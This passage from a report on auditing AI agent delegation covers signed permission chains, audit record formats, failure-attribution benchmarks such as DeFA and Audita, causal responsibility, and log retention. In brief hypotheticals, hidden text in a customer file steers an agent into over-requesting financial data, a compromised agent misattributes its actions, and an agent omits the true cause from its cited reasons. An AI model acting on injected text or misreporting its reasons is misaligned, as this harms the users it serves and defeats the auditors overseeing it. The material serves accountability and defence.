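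This only works if tools apply the narrowed permission. If the refund tool checks B's own credentials instead, B can issue a refund during Osei's task, and the log will show a valid credential. Software also has to determine which of two permissions is narrower, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that the answer depends on the field of work. Comparing two spending limits is easy, but deciding whether permission to "check a customer's credit" includes requesting ten years of bank statements is harder.

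Several proposals would let an auditor check afterwards whether permissions narrowed at each hand-over. In *AIP* (2026), whoever starts the chain signs the first block of a token, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed block to the same token that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and describes the purpose. A block that widens any permission fails verification. *HDP* (2026) also adds a signed record at each hand-over, and any recipient can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key and the current session's identifier.

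*SentinelAgent* (2026) uses a separate token for each hand-over and defines an unbroken chain $\tau_0, \ldots, \tau_n$ by three conditions. The first token must come from a human user, each token's recipient must be the next one's sender, and each token after the first must contain a fingerprint of the one before:

$$\mathrm{dst}(\tau_i) = \mathrm{src}(\tau_{i+1}), \qquad h(\tau_i) = H(\tau_{i-1})$$

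In the credit check, the tokens run from Osei to A, from A to B, and from B to the skill. If the middle token disappears, an auditor sees one token that ends at A and another that starts at B, with a fingerprint that doesn't match. The chain reveals the lost hand-over, which an ordinary log would not. But the chain shows no gap if B acts with its own credentials and no token.

### Withdrawing permission

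Osei may withdraw the permission while B is still working. The IETF's AIMS draft deals with this partly through short-lived credentials. Systems can also subscribe to notices of revoked sessions and suspected misuse, and after receiving one they must stop using the tokens and stored decisions it affects. *AGENTCAP* (2026) is stricter. Its verifier checks for a revocation at every step from the latest hand-over back to the original grant, without relying on any earlier result.

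An agent's authority is harder to trace when it serves several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called VERA that can revoke one link in a network of delegations. Under VERA, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path still authorizes it. Suppose Osei and a colleague have each authorized agent B to query the credit service. If only Osei withdraws permission, B can go on querying, so its log needs to show whose permission it used for each query.

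These checks determine whether a call may go ahead now, but an investigator needs to know whether a past call was allowed when it was made. Suppose Osei withdrew permission at 10:05, the skill called the service at 10:06, and its token was due to expire at 10:30. The call would look authorized from the token alone. The investigator also needs a record of when Osei withdrew permission, and would want to know when B's harness received the notice.

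### Identifiers that travel with the task

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a record for such changes as one of four linked types:

- An *interaction record* contains what the user asked for, approved or refused.
- A *delegation record* shows who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- An *authorization transition record* gives the permissions before and after a change, what triggered the change, and who made it.
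- An *action record* describes a call at the point where it took effect.

To link these records, each request carries a few identifiers in its access token or HTTP headers. A trace identifier stays the same throughout the task, and a parent identifier refers to the event that led to the current one. Other fields identify the party acting, the party it acts for, and the chain so far. When the credit service receives the skill's request, it can copy these fields into its own action record, which describes the request as it arrived rather than as B reported it.

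Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Linked records would help show which agent stopped looking for a cheap fare, and the user needs to know that to ask the right company for a refund.

Their draft dates from September 2026, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It reports no tests, and its field names are placeholders. The IETF's AIMS draft is further along but requires less. Its minimum audit fields include the agent, the user and a correlation identifier, but not any agents between the user and that agent. An entry naming B and Osei would meet this minimum without mentioning A, although the draft also recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain.

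Each identifier must also keep referring to the same agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer, and specifies agent identifiers that the platform never reassigns. If a platform gave a deleted agent's identifier to a new one, the old log entries would seem to describe the new agent.

### Four formats compared

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes another format, in which every event carries the identifier of its delegation. The table compares this format with Besanson's attribution tuple, Surapani and colleagues' tuple for describing a tool call, and the action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft.

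| What an investigator needs | Besanson | Surapani and colleagues | Mishra and Sharad | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original principal | First name in the chain | First name in the chain | Required | "On behalf of" field |
| Agents in between | Full chain | Full chain | Through an optional link to the parent delegation | Full chain |
| Who chose the action and who carried it out | Separate fields | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
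| Tool or target | Tool | Target and operation | Tool and type of action | Target and operation |
| Arguments of the call | No | Yes | No | Not in the example record |
| Authority in force | What the whole chain holds in common | Delegated scope | Delegation identifier only | Scope and expiry |
| Rules checked, with results | Yes | No | No | No |
| What prompted the action | No | Provenance field | No | Link to the preceding event |

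The provenance field in Surapani and colleagues' tuple comes from a distinction between two graphs. The delegation graph shows who held authority and who passed it on. The provenance graph shows where content came from, such as a user's instruction, a retrieved document or a tool's output. An investigator who suspects that a document misled B needs the provenance graph, because the document never held authority and therefore doesn't appear in the delegation graph. Surapani and colleagues offer the tuple as a shared vocabulary for comparing systems, so it doesn't specify how a harness should fill in the field.

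They are also the only ones of the four that give a separate place in the hierarchy to the operator, the organisation that configured the agent and chose its tools. This could matter a lot for answerability, since the operator may have more to explain than Osei does.

None of the formats has a separate field for a skill. An implementer could list the skill as a tool or as another agent, but the investigator would also want to know its version, its publisher and how B found it. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying each tool to its version, source registry and a fingerprint of its description, and the same details would help with skills.

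Besanson focuses mostly on how a chain can become unreadable. If A's harness condenses B's work into "the agent decided to run a credit check", a reader can no longer tell from the log whether A or B made the decision. Besanson calls the gradual loss of the link to the principal "attribution dilution", and requires each agent's entries to be attached in full below the hand-over that led to them, so that the log forms a tree. Some actions also need the authority of several principals, such as a purchase that a requester, a manager and the finance department must all approve. By default, Besanson requires the authority of every principal, and a system may accept that of any one of them only if its designers have said so in advance.

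These ideas about attribution remain mostly untested. Besanson ran 50 simulations of a purchasing task with 1,000 orders each, comparing five ways of enforcing rules. With SARC, no order that broke the approval rule went through, compared with about 27 per simulation when checks came only afterwards. A program also confirmed that every action in the SARC logs had a non-empty attribution chain, but such a chain can still lack links. The experiment tested enforcement and didn't measure attribution completeness, the share of steps whose whole chain an auditor can recover.

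### What time windows get wrong

Without these fields, investigators usually reconstruct a task by grouping events that happened close together or share a trace identifier. Suppose Osei gives A two tasks, the credit check and a market summary, and A passes both to B.

| Time | Event in B's log | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The skill requests a credit report, but the request times out | Credit check |
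| 10:00:04 | B reads a market report | Market summary |
| 10:00:09 | B posts a summary in a sales channel | Market summary |
| 10:01:30 | The skill repeats its request and receives the report | Credit check |

An investigator who groups events less than 30 seconds apart will put the first three together and leave the retry on its own. The post in the sales channel then seems to belong to the credit check, which might suggest that B disclosed the customer's finances. A two-minute limit includes the retry but merges the two tasks. Every limit gives a wrong grouping, because the events of one task lie between those of the other.

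A trace links events that caused one another, such as a request and the calls it triggered, so a trace identifier doesn't establish which delegation authorized an action. An agent that works in parallel or retries after a failure can produce many unconnected traces under one delegation, and a single trace can contain work done under several. Session identifiers have similar problems, since a retry may start a new session and each agent may have its own.

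Mishra and Sharad prove that nobody can in general recover the missing information from such a log, because if no field depends on the delegation, two different assignments of events to delegations leave identical logs. This argument closely resembles the same-records lemma of Zhao and colleagues. Mishra and Sharad's six-event illustration fails because the two assignments it compares are identical, but the general proof doesn't depend on it. Some events in a real log may still be unambiguous. For example, if only one of Osei's tasks gave B permission to query the credit service, an investigator who had the grants could assign both credit requests correctly.

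Mishra and Sharad measured how badly the usual methods do by simulating a company with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three kinds of workflow 3,000 times each, with trace identifiers on 60 to 80 percent of events. They tried time windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes and reported the best result. The table gives medians for each workflow, with the fifth percentile in brackets.

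| Workflow | Unconnected pieces per delegation | Share of a delegation's events found by trace | Share found by time window | Possible groupings with time windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work across tools | 35 | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 169 |
| Agents that create other agents | 1 | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 10,856 |
| Retries and changes of plan | 55 | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 130 |

Grouping by trace missed almost everything in two of the workflows. It did well in the second workflow only because the simulation happened to give each delegation one connected trace. Time windows look much better, but the measure counts only missed events, not events wrongly included from other tasks, so a window covering the whole day would score 100 percent. Mishra and Sharad don't report how many events were wrongly included, which is what an investigator would most want to know before accusing someone.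 The number of possible groupings gives some idea of the problem but is hard to interpret, because grouping by trace left only one possibility in each workflow, which was usually wrong.

A combined method, meant to resemble what security teams do now, found all of a delegation's events even at the fifth percentile but left between 1,107 and 107,718 possible groupings. The paper's text gives the 10,856 figure for grouping by trace and the 79 percent figure for the combined method, but its results table gives both for time windows.

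Mishra and Sharad's own method gets a perfect score by construction. A gateway between the agents and their tools attaches a delegation identifier to each call and also supplies the correct answers for the test. The score covers only calls that pass through the gateway, a share set at about 80 percent in the simulation. The experiment therefore shows how unreliable guessing can be under the simulated conditions, but not how well the identifiers would work in a real company.

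In a smaller test with real tool calls, the additional fields increased an event's size from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 percent of calls. Questions that had taken 6 to 14 steps of matching and joining logs to answer took one to three.

The source of the identifier matters as much as its presence. If agents can write the identifier themselves, a compromised agent can attribute its actions to somebody else's delegation. Mishra and Sharad therefore have the gateway issue each identifier and tie it to a signed-in user. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks the call "unbound", so an auditor can distinguish an action with no known delegation from a gap in the log.

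A user can also split an improper task across many delegations, for example by having agents read one confidential document under each of ten delegations and send the results outside under an eleventh. Searching the records of any single delegation would reveal little, but searching all records for that user would still connect the eleven.

This format makes the link to a parent delegation optional, which makes the format weaker for the credit check. B can receive a new delegation linked to A's or inherit A's identifier. If it inherits the identifier, an investigator can find everything done for Osei and see which agent did each part, but may not be able to tell that A handed the task to B.

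### What a complete chain proves

With a complete and correctly signed chain, the investigator of the credit check can establish that someone using Osei's account allowed A to query outside services, that A passed this permission to B and B to the skill, and that the permission had not expired when the skill made its call. If A, B or the skill exceeded its permission, the chain shows which one did. To confirm that Osei had not already withdrawn the permission, the investigator also needs a complete, dated record of withdrawals.

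The chain of permissions does not show who caused the disclosure. It could be the same whether A described the task too vaguely, B chose an unsuitable skill, the skill requested too much, or the credit service returned more than the skill requested. To identify the cause, the investigator would need the instructions, the arguments and the results, and might still have to work out what would have happened if one party had acted differently.

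The chain also doesn't show that Osei wanted the customer's full financial history. Osei asked whether a customer could afford a larger order, and someone or something had to turn that question into permission to query outside services. The IETF's AIMS draft leaves this translation out of scope. The purpose field in *AIP* and the interaction record of Kühlewind and Birkholz would preserve some of the original request, but a person would still have to judge whether the skill's request was a reasonable way to answer Osei's question. Permission for each step doesn't imply permission for the combination. Osei might have been happy for B to read a confidential file and to send an email, but not to email the file's contents.

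What the principal intended and what the agent was permitted to do differ most when an outsider manipulates the agent. Suppose the customer's file contains hidden text telling any AI that reads it to request a full financial history. Mishra and Sharad would attribute the request to Osei's delegation because it ran under that authority, and they say their method doesn't determine whether the principal intended an action. *HDP* presents its signed chain partly as a way for agents to distinguish delegated instructions from injected ones. That should help B reject an instruction that arrives without a valid chain, but if the hidden text misleads A, A can still sign a valid hand-over to B.

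## How well can an investigator tell from the log who caused a failure?

The best published method identifies the right agent from an ordinary log in about seven out of ten failures, and the exact step in about half. It does much worse on long runs, and the tests behind these figures assume that every failure has a single culprit. An investigator can learn more by re-running the system with one action changed, but only if its developers planned for this.

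### Finding the decisive step

Researchers call this task *failure attribution* and often measure it with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs from teams of agents that failed at their tasks. For each log, a method has to name the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The original methods used a language model as a judge, which read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it until one step remained. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) notes that the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and only 14.2 percent for naming the step.

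*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best results of 2026 on all 184 logs, with an accuracy of 72.3 percent for the agent and 52.7 percent for the step. In DeFA, a model works out which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and what effects they had, and chooses one of them as the decisive error. In one log, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five shared films instead of six. DeFA chose step 16, which matches the benchmark's label, because the table contained the missing film but the second agent left it out of the comparison.

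Deng and colleagues ran every method with the same models, and the table shows the results for one of them, GLM-5.2. Each figure in the first two rows is the best result from a group of methods, so figures in the same row can come from different methods.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three original methods | 62.5% | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| Four later methods | 63.6% | 43.5% | 69.0% |
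| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The original methods find the exact step about twice as often here as in 2025, so part of the progress comes from newer models or a different test set-up. DeFA's advantage nearly disappears when an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once did better than DeFA by that measure. Other benchmarks, such as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also report accuracy with a tolerance. A near miss may be enough for a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it can point to the wrong party. In the film example, step 19 would count as a near miss, although it only repeated an error that an agent had made at step 16.

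Accuracy also falls as logs get longer. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step 17.2 percent of the time, and an agent that works for hours can take far more steps. A stronger model might do better, but Deng and colleagues did not test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

In *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the log, and a second, trained program ranks the steps using the internal activations they produced in the model instead of the model's written opinion. On the two parts of Who&When, this program ranked the right step first more often than the best comparison method did, by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points.

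Some causes may never appear in the log. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many commercial models do not reveal their reasoning, so the original mistake may lie in text that only the developer can read. In that case, the log contains only the first visible consequence of the mistake.

### Can a benchmark be too easy?

DeFA does much better on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. On a sample of text logs, it identifies the responsible agent in 85.4 percent of cases and the step where the run went wrong in 80.3 percent. The benchmark's developers made each of its 12,326 failures by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting one error, so they know exactly where the run went wrong. But an injected error may be easier to recognise than one an agent makes by itself.

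Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tried to identify the faulty step in agent logs with a simple classifier that counts the words in one step at a time. In one log, an agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. The classifier cannot compare the two steps to check that claim. Even so, it picked the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95.2 percent of the logs from another.

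In 310 of the first system's 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, which gave models another clue. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 percent, about 41 points above an untrained GPT-4.1. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while untrained models lost at most nine. DeFA uses untrained models, so it is less likely to depend on this clue, but Xu and Gao did not test it.

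The same study also compared injected and natural failures, using a benchmark that mixes the two. The word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3 percent overall. The classifier was right on 65.7 percent of injected failures and 20.0 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1 percent of injected failures and 54.5 percent of natural ones. The type of task may explain some of this difference, because every coding failure was injected. Still, an investigator will mostly deal with natural failures, so the lower scores on Who&When, where the errors were not injected, are probably the better guide.

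Scoring against a single label may also be too strict, because experts can disagree about which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore scores models against several expert views. Models do well on this test when researchers sample several answers from each, which suggests that some of their "wrong" answers on other benchmarks were defensible. This doesn't help an investigator decide which defensible answer to act on.

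### Reading a log and testing a cause

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if a step had been different, which a log does not record. In DeFA's final stage, a model predicts whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, but nobody makes the correction and reruns the agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it by reading a finished log.

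In one study of attacks on agents, the malicious text arrived in a response from an outside service in 84.9 percent of the successful attacks. This figure mostly reflected the design of the test, since 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks in the test set delivered their attack that way. It is therefore weak evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to test claims about what caused a failure with an experiment. The experimenter restores the system to a saved point before the failure, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the run continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that took false statements from a model's own earlier thoughts and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or memory. This change raised the rate at which models openly corrected the statements by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading one of the original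 logs would have seen a model repeating a mistake, with no sign that the text's labelled source affected whether the model corrected it.

The experimenter also has to decide how much to undo. Suppose an agent misread an instruction and then deleted a file. Correcting the instruction in the agent's history while leaving the file deleted tests how the agent reacts to what it reads. To test the total effect of the misreading, the experimenter has to go back to a point before it and let everything that follows change.

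Restoring a system exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and replaced the model with a fixed rule so that it could not add variation. They then compared runs restored from the saved states with the original runs. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the originals, and 20 differed when the failure rate was 20 percent.

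The restored runs always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed a problem. The saved copies also had identical fingerprints, but they lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that position, all 24 restored runs matched the originals. Pakhomov and Nijkamp conclude that anyone who relies on a replay should first measure how well an unchanged replay matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any earlier method of tracing agent failures.

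### When one culprit is the wrong answer

Even with a perfect replay, an investigator needs a rule for turning the results into a finding. The simplest is the *but-for test*, which counts an action as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works when one mistake leads to one failure, but it can give the wrong answer in other cases.

*Redundancy* is one difficulty. Suppose two planning agents each order a warehouse robot to speed up near a worker, and either order alone would have been enough to cause an accident. Removing either order changes nothing because the other remains, so neither planner counts as a cause under the but-for test. A judge that must name one culprit will have no good reason to pick one planner over the other.

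Another is *pre-emption*, in which one cause acts before another can. Suppose agent A sends a confidential file to a stranger, and agent B was set to send the same file if A did not. The stranger would have received the file without A's action, so A is not a cause under the but-for test, even though A sent it. A judge looking for the earliest mistake may blame B if B got its instructions first, even though B never sent anything.

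The fault may also be an omission. If a supervising agent was supposed to halt the robot when a worker came near but did nothing, the log has no entry for the missing halt, so a method that selects among the logged steps can't identify it.

Letting a judge name several culprits doesn't solve the problem, partly because the answers are harder to score. Xu and Gao examined a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent on a common measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent. But it gave exactly the right set in only 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for GPT-4.1.

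### Degrees of responsibility

Theories of *actual causation* try to say what caused a particular event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. Du and Chen use a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who developed an earlier version with Judea Pearl. Let $X$ be a set of actions or omissions. $X$ is a cause of a harm if changing everything in $X$ would have prevented the harm, perhaps while holding some other facts $W$ as they actually were. $X$ must also be minimal, so that no smaller part of it passes the same test. The *degree of responsibility* is then

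$$\rho(X, W) = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

where $|X|$ and $|W|$ are the numbers of items in the two sets. A party's degree is the highest value among all the causes that include one of its actions or omissions. A party that appears in none gets zero.

For the two planners, there are four possibilities:

| First order | Second order | Accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Given | Yes (this is what happened) |
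| Withheld | Given | Yes |
| Given | Withheld | Yes |
| Withheld | Withheld | No |

Only withholding both orders prevents the accident, so $X$ contains both and $W$ is empty. Each planner's degree is 1/(2 + 0), or one half. With three such orders, each planner's degree would be one third.

The set $W$ matters in the case of the confidential file. Changing A's action alone wouldn't prevent the harm, because B would then send the file. But if we hold fixed the fact that B did not send it, changing A's action does prevent the harm. So $X$ contains A's sending of the file, and $W$ contains B's inaction. A's degree is therefore 1/(1 + 1), or one half, and B's is zero.

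A party's degree of responsibility measures how directly the outcome depended on it. An investigator has to judge separately whether the party did anything wrong. The degrees are not shares of blame, so they need not add up to one. If a dispatcher passed the planners' orders on to the robot, the accident could not have happened without the dispatcher, so its degree is 1, as is the robot's. Both degrees are twice that of either planner, although the dispatcher and the robot only did as they were told.

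### How Audita reaches a verdict

Audita combines this calculation with records designed for it. Du and Chen developed it for groups of robots controlled by language models, but the same design could cover software agents. Every message between parties includes its author, citations to the earlier messages it is based on, its intended effect, and a digital signature. The system rejects any command without citations.

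After an accident, an investigator states the harm as a condition that a program can check, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita then works through the following steps:

1. It follows the citations backwards from the harm to collect the messages that may have contributed, and adds any required actions that nobody took.
2. It checks whether each command's stated effect actually happened and contributed to the harm, and drops the commands that fail. An order that a supervisor stopped in time goes no further.
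3. It searches for the smallest sets of actions and omissions whose change would have prevented the harm, and calculates the degrees.
4. It replays the incident with each set changed, and reports a cause only if the risk of harm falls by a chosen margin.

With the citations, the investigator doesn't have to infer who acted on what, as DeFA's model does, but they are the agent's own account. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the evidence that supports a decision from whatever influenced it. Their example is a false entry in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without supporting it. An agent that has to cite its reasons might list the supporting evidence and leave out the entry that caused the action.

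For each party, Audita reports four findings modelled on negligence law: the obligations that applied to the party (*duty*), any it violated (*breach*), its degree of responsibility (*causation*), and the outcome and its severity (*harm*). A party is *culpable* only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the harm.

In the credit check from the previous section, the outside service would have disclosed nothing if Osei had not asked about the customer. Osei's question is therefore a cause of the disclosure, with a degree of 1, but Osei had every right to ask it. The skill's request was also a cause, and the skill breached a duty by making it if the rules allowed the skill to ask only for a credit rating. Conversely, a planner that skipped a required review breached a duty but did not cause the accident if its order never took effect.

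### How well does it work?

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a team of language models solving school maths problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen introduced faults and confirmed the causes by replay. Their main measure, *responsibility error*, adds up the differences between each party's reported and true degree of responsibility, so lower is better.

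| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one action at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to them | 0.159 |

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages how much difference a party makes across all combinations of the other parties. With the smallest of three models, its error was 0.041, lower than Audita's 0.111.

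Without its duties, Audita did no better than changing one action at a time, so the duties account for its whole lead over that method. The comparison also favours Audita because Du and Chen defined the true degrees using the same theory of causation and the same duties. A judge that can name only one party will lose points when two were responsible. The results show how much naming only one party leaves out, but they are weaker evidence that Audita's degrees match what a court or an experienced investigator would conclude.

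Joint causes were also far more common than Du and Chen expected. They report that a solver and the aggregator were both responsible in 95 to 98 percent of incidents across three sets of runs. One of their counts, 43 of 47, is only 91 percent, but the total, 138 of 145, is still 95 percent. The solver made the error, and the aggregator had a duty that would have stopped it if carried out, so most of these cases are joint because the designers gave the aggregator that duty. But many real systems have a similar checker. In 58.7 percent of the Who&When logs, a verifier or coordinator did not flag the decisive error another agent made, and the benchmark's label does not record this.

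Du and Chen built *CulpaBench*, a set of more than 1,000 simulated physical accidents in a facility with several robots. They based most of the accident patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents. The table gives the average responsibility error for five patterns when the judge reads the whole log at once.

| Pattern | Audita | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders, each sufficient | 0.000 | 0.500 |
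| Two orders, one of which never took effect | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Dangerous order stopped, later order causes the accident | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Required halt never given | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Error passed down a chain of agents | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The judge did well when only one party was to blame, including in this form of pre-emption, where the stopped order played no part in the accident and no backup was waiting. The first two patterns produce the same messages and differ only in whether the second order reached the robot's machinery. A method that reads only the messages therefore cannot get both right. The judge named one culprit in each.

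Audita's perfect scores mainly show that the program applies its definition correctly, because Du and Chen calculated the right answers from the same definition, though with a separately written program. They acknowledge that none of the 42 accident records involves two independently sufficient causes. They included this pattern because lawyers and philosophers have long treated it as a hard case, so it may matter less in practice than in theory.

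A more practical test used 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita never named a culprit, while the model judges named one in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer. In another test, the party at fault had failed to stop a machine before a worker entered. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 percent of runs unless the prompt listed the party at fault as a candidate. These judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, which was an old model when the paper appeared, and a current one might answer "none" more often. Until someone tests this, an investigator who uses a model would be wise to give it a list of everyone who had a duty to act, and to try it first on accidents with no culprit.

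### Causing harm and being at fault

Audita's findings of fault depend heavily on the duties it is given. Du and Chen kept the causes in a set of incidents fixed and changed only the standard of duty. The degrees of responsibility stayed the same, but the culpability finding flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. For example, a supervising agent that halted a robot three seconds after a worker came near would breach its duty if the rules allowed two seconds, but not if they allowed five.

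Du and Chen therefore say that a verdict should always include the standard it is based on. They require a registered list of duties, so that nobody can invent a duty after the accident. But a firm that writes its own list could make the duties so lenient that nobody ever breaches them.

There is also a limit to what any list of duties can achieve. A solver agent can follow every rule and show consistent working, but still get a wrong answer that leads to harm. Du and Chen call this an *honest error*. They consider standards of breach based only on the record of what a party did and what information it had. Such a standard is *sound* if it clears everything a rule-following party could do, and *complete* if it catches every wrong output that caused harm. No such standard can be both where honest errors are possible, because a sound standard has to clear them and a complete one has to catch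 them. Du and Chen call this result the *completeness barrier*.

The proof is short because the two requirements plainly conflict. Du and Chen add that any standard that met both could also be used to determine whether an answer is correct. As stated, this claim is empty, because its assumptions guarantee that honest errors occur, so no standard can meet both requirements. The underlying idea is still sound, because catching every harmful error, and clearing rule-following parties only when their answers were right, would require knowing which answers were right.

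An investigator can sometimes identify an error from evidence outside the log, for example by redoing a calculation or asking an airline whether a booking exists. But identifying an honest error doesn't make it a breach. Audita did slightly better in the maths test without the correct answers because, when it had them, it classed honest errors as breaches, contrary to the reference verdicts. An auditor who doesn't class honest errors as breaches will sometimes find a harm with a known cause but no breach, which leaves open who should answer for it.

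Separating cause from fault also protects parties from being framed. Insiders with valid keys can deliberately make a party that followed every rule a real cause of harm, but Audita still does not classify that party as culpable.

### What the method requires

Audita has not been tried on physical robots or in a deployed system. All the accidents in CulpaBench are simulated, and each harm begins at a definite moment. The method does not cover damage that builds up gradually, such as a thousand slightly unfair decisions with no clear threshold.

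Exact replay requires a *pinned* system, meaning the operator has fixed the model's weights, the software versions and the random numbers. Replays must also run one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together can change rounding and therefore the model's output. Most firms that use a commercial model over the internet cannot control these conditions, so for them Audita repeats the replay many times and estimates how much the change reduces the risk of harm. It also reports how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, since a poor match suggests that the replayed system no longer behaves like the one that caused the accident.

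The search for causes also becomes slow, because the time it takes roughly doubles with each additional action to consider. It took about a second with 8 actions and about a minute with 14, so 20 would take about an hour. That may be acceptable for one serious accident, provided the second step has already removed most of the irrelevant messages.

Audita also can't detect influence that bypasses the recorded channel, such as one agent changing a shared file that another agent reads. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible to Audita. In 1,200 simulated cases, Audita never shifted the missing responsibility onto another party. But when it clears a party, it does so based only on the recorded evidence.

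Most firms today have only an ordinary log, without citations or a way to replay the run. Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita under these conditions, on the Who&When logs. It named the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases and the right step in 32.1 percent. Judges using the same model scored 41.3 to 51.1 percent on the agent and 25.5 to 33.7 percent on the step. Du and Chen describe this as matching the judges, although the best judge was about ten points ahead on the agent. DeFA scored much higher, at 72.3 percent on the agent and 52.7 percent on the step, but it used a newer model. For a firm with an ordinary log, a method like DeFA is currently the better choice, but it still names the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases, so its answer is a lead to check against other evidence.

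## What can be recovered when logs are missing or split between companies?

An investigator can sometimes tell which agent wrote a passage from the passage itself, if the agents' developers prepared for this. Details that left no trace cannot be recovered. When several companies each hold part of a log, nobody has yet shown how they could reach a joint verdict without one of them seeing the whole log.

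Suppose that in the credit check, agent A belongs to Osei's firm, agent B belongs to a broker, and a software company runs the skill. Both agents use rented models. The customer complains after six weeks.

### How records disappear

The model providers' copies of prompts and responses would be useful for checking both agents' logs, but after six weeks the providers have probably deleted them. By default, OpenAI keeps this content in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* commits the company to deleting it within 30 days. Both companies allow longer storage in some cases, such as when the law requires it.

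OpenAI and Anthropic both keep stored agent sessions until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps enterprise customers' compliance logs for 30 days and cannot restore them afterwards, so customers who need them for longer have to download them continuously. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the activity feed in its compliance service goes back six years, and the company may keep for up to two years any content that its safety systems have flagged.

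Some customers leave no copy with the provider. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes *zero data retention*, under which the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its newest models, and in August Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) called this another area where the two rivals were diverging. The gap seems to have narrowed since. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use those models without the company storing their content, and sealed safety data goes to the customer's own storage. One of OpenAI's zero-retention options also requires storage that the customer controls.

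These arrangements protect confidential data, but a copy in the firm's own storage lacks at least some of the independence that makes the provider's copy useful.

A provider's terms also cover only its own systems. If a model hosted by OpenAI sends data to an outside tool server, that server's operator decides how long to keep it. An investigator of the credit check may therefore face half a dozen deletion schedules. The complete chain can be reconstructed only until the first company deletes its part because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, reconstruction requires all the intermediate logs to be available and searchable at the time of the investigation.

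Records can also lose their connection to the text they describe. In an example from Nian and colleagues, someone forwards an agent's output into a ticketing system, which strips the metadata. Osei might do the same by pasting A's answer into an email. In both cases, the text no longer has anything attached to show which agent wrote what.

### Two limits on recovery

Nian and colleagues set two bounds on what anyone can recover afterwards. The first is that no analysis can restore a field that left no trace. Suppose the credit service's log is missing. If B quotes three years of account balances in its answer, an investigator can infer that B had access to them, but if B answers only that the customer can afford the order, nobody can tell from that answer how much data the service returned.

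The second limit is that a signature can't show whether a log was edited before it was signed. If the broker signs its log only after the complaint, the signature can't rule out edits made during the six weeks before.

### Reading authorship from the final text

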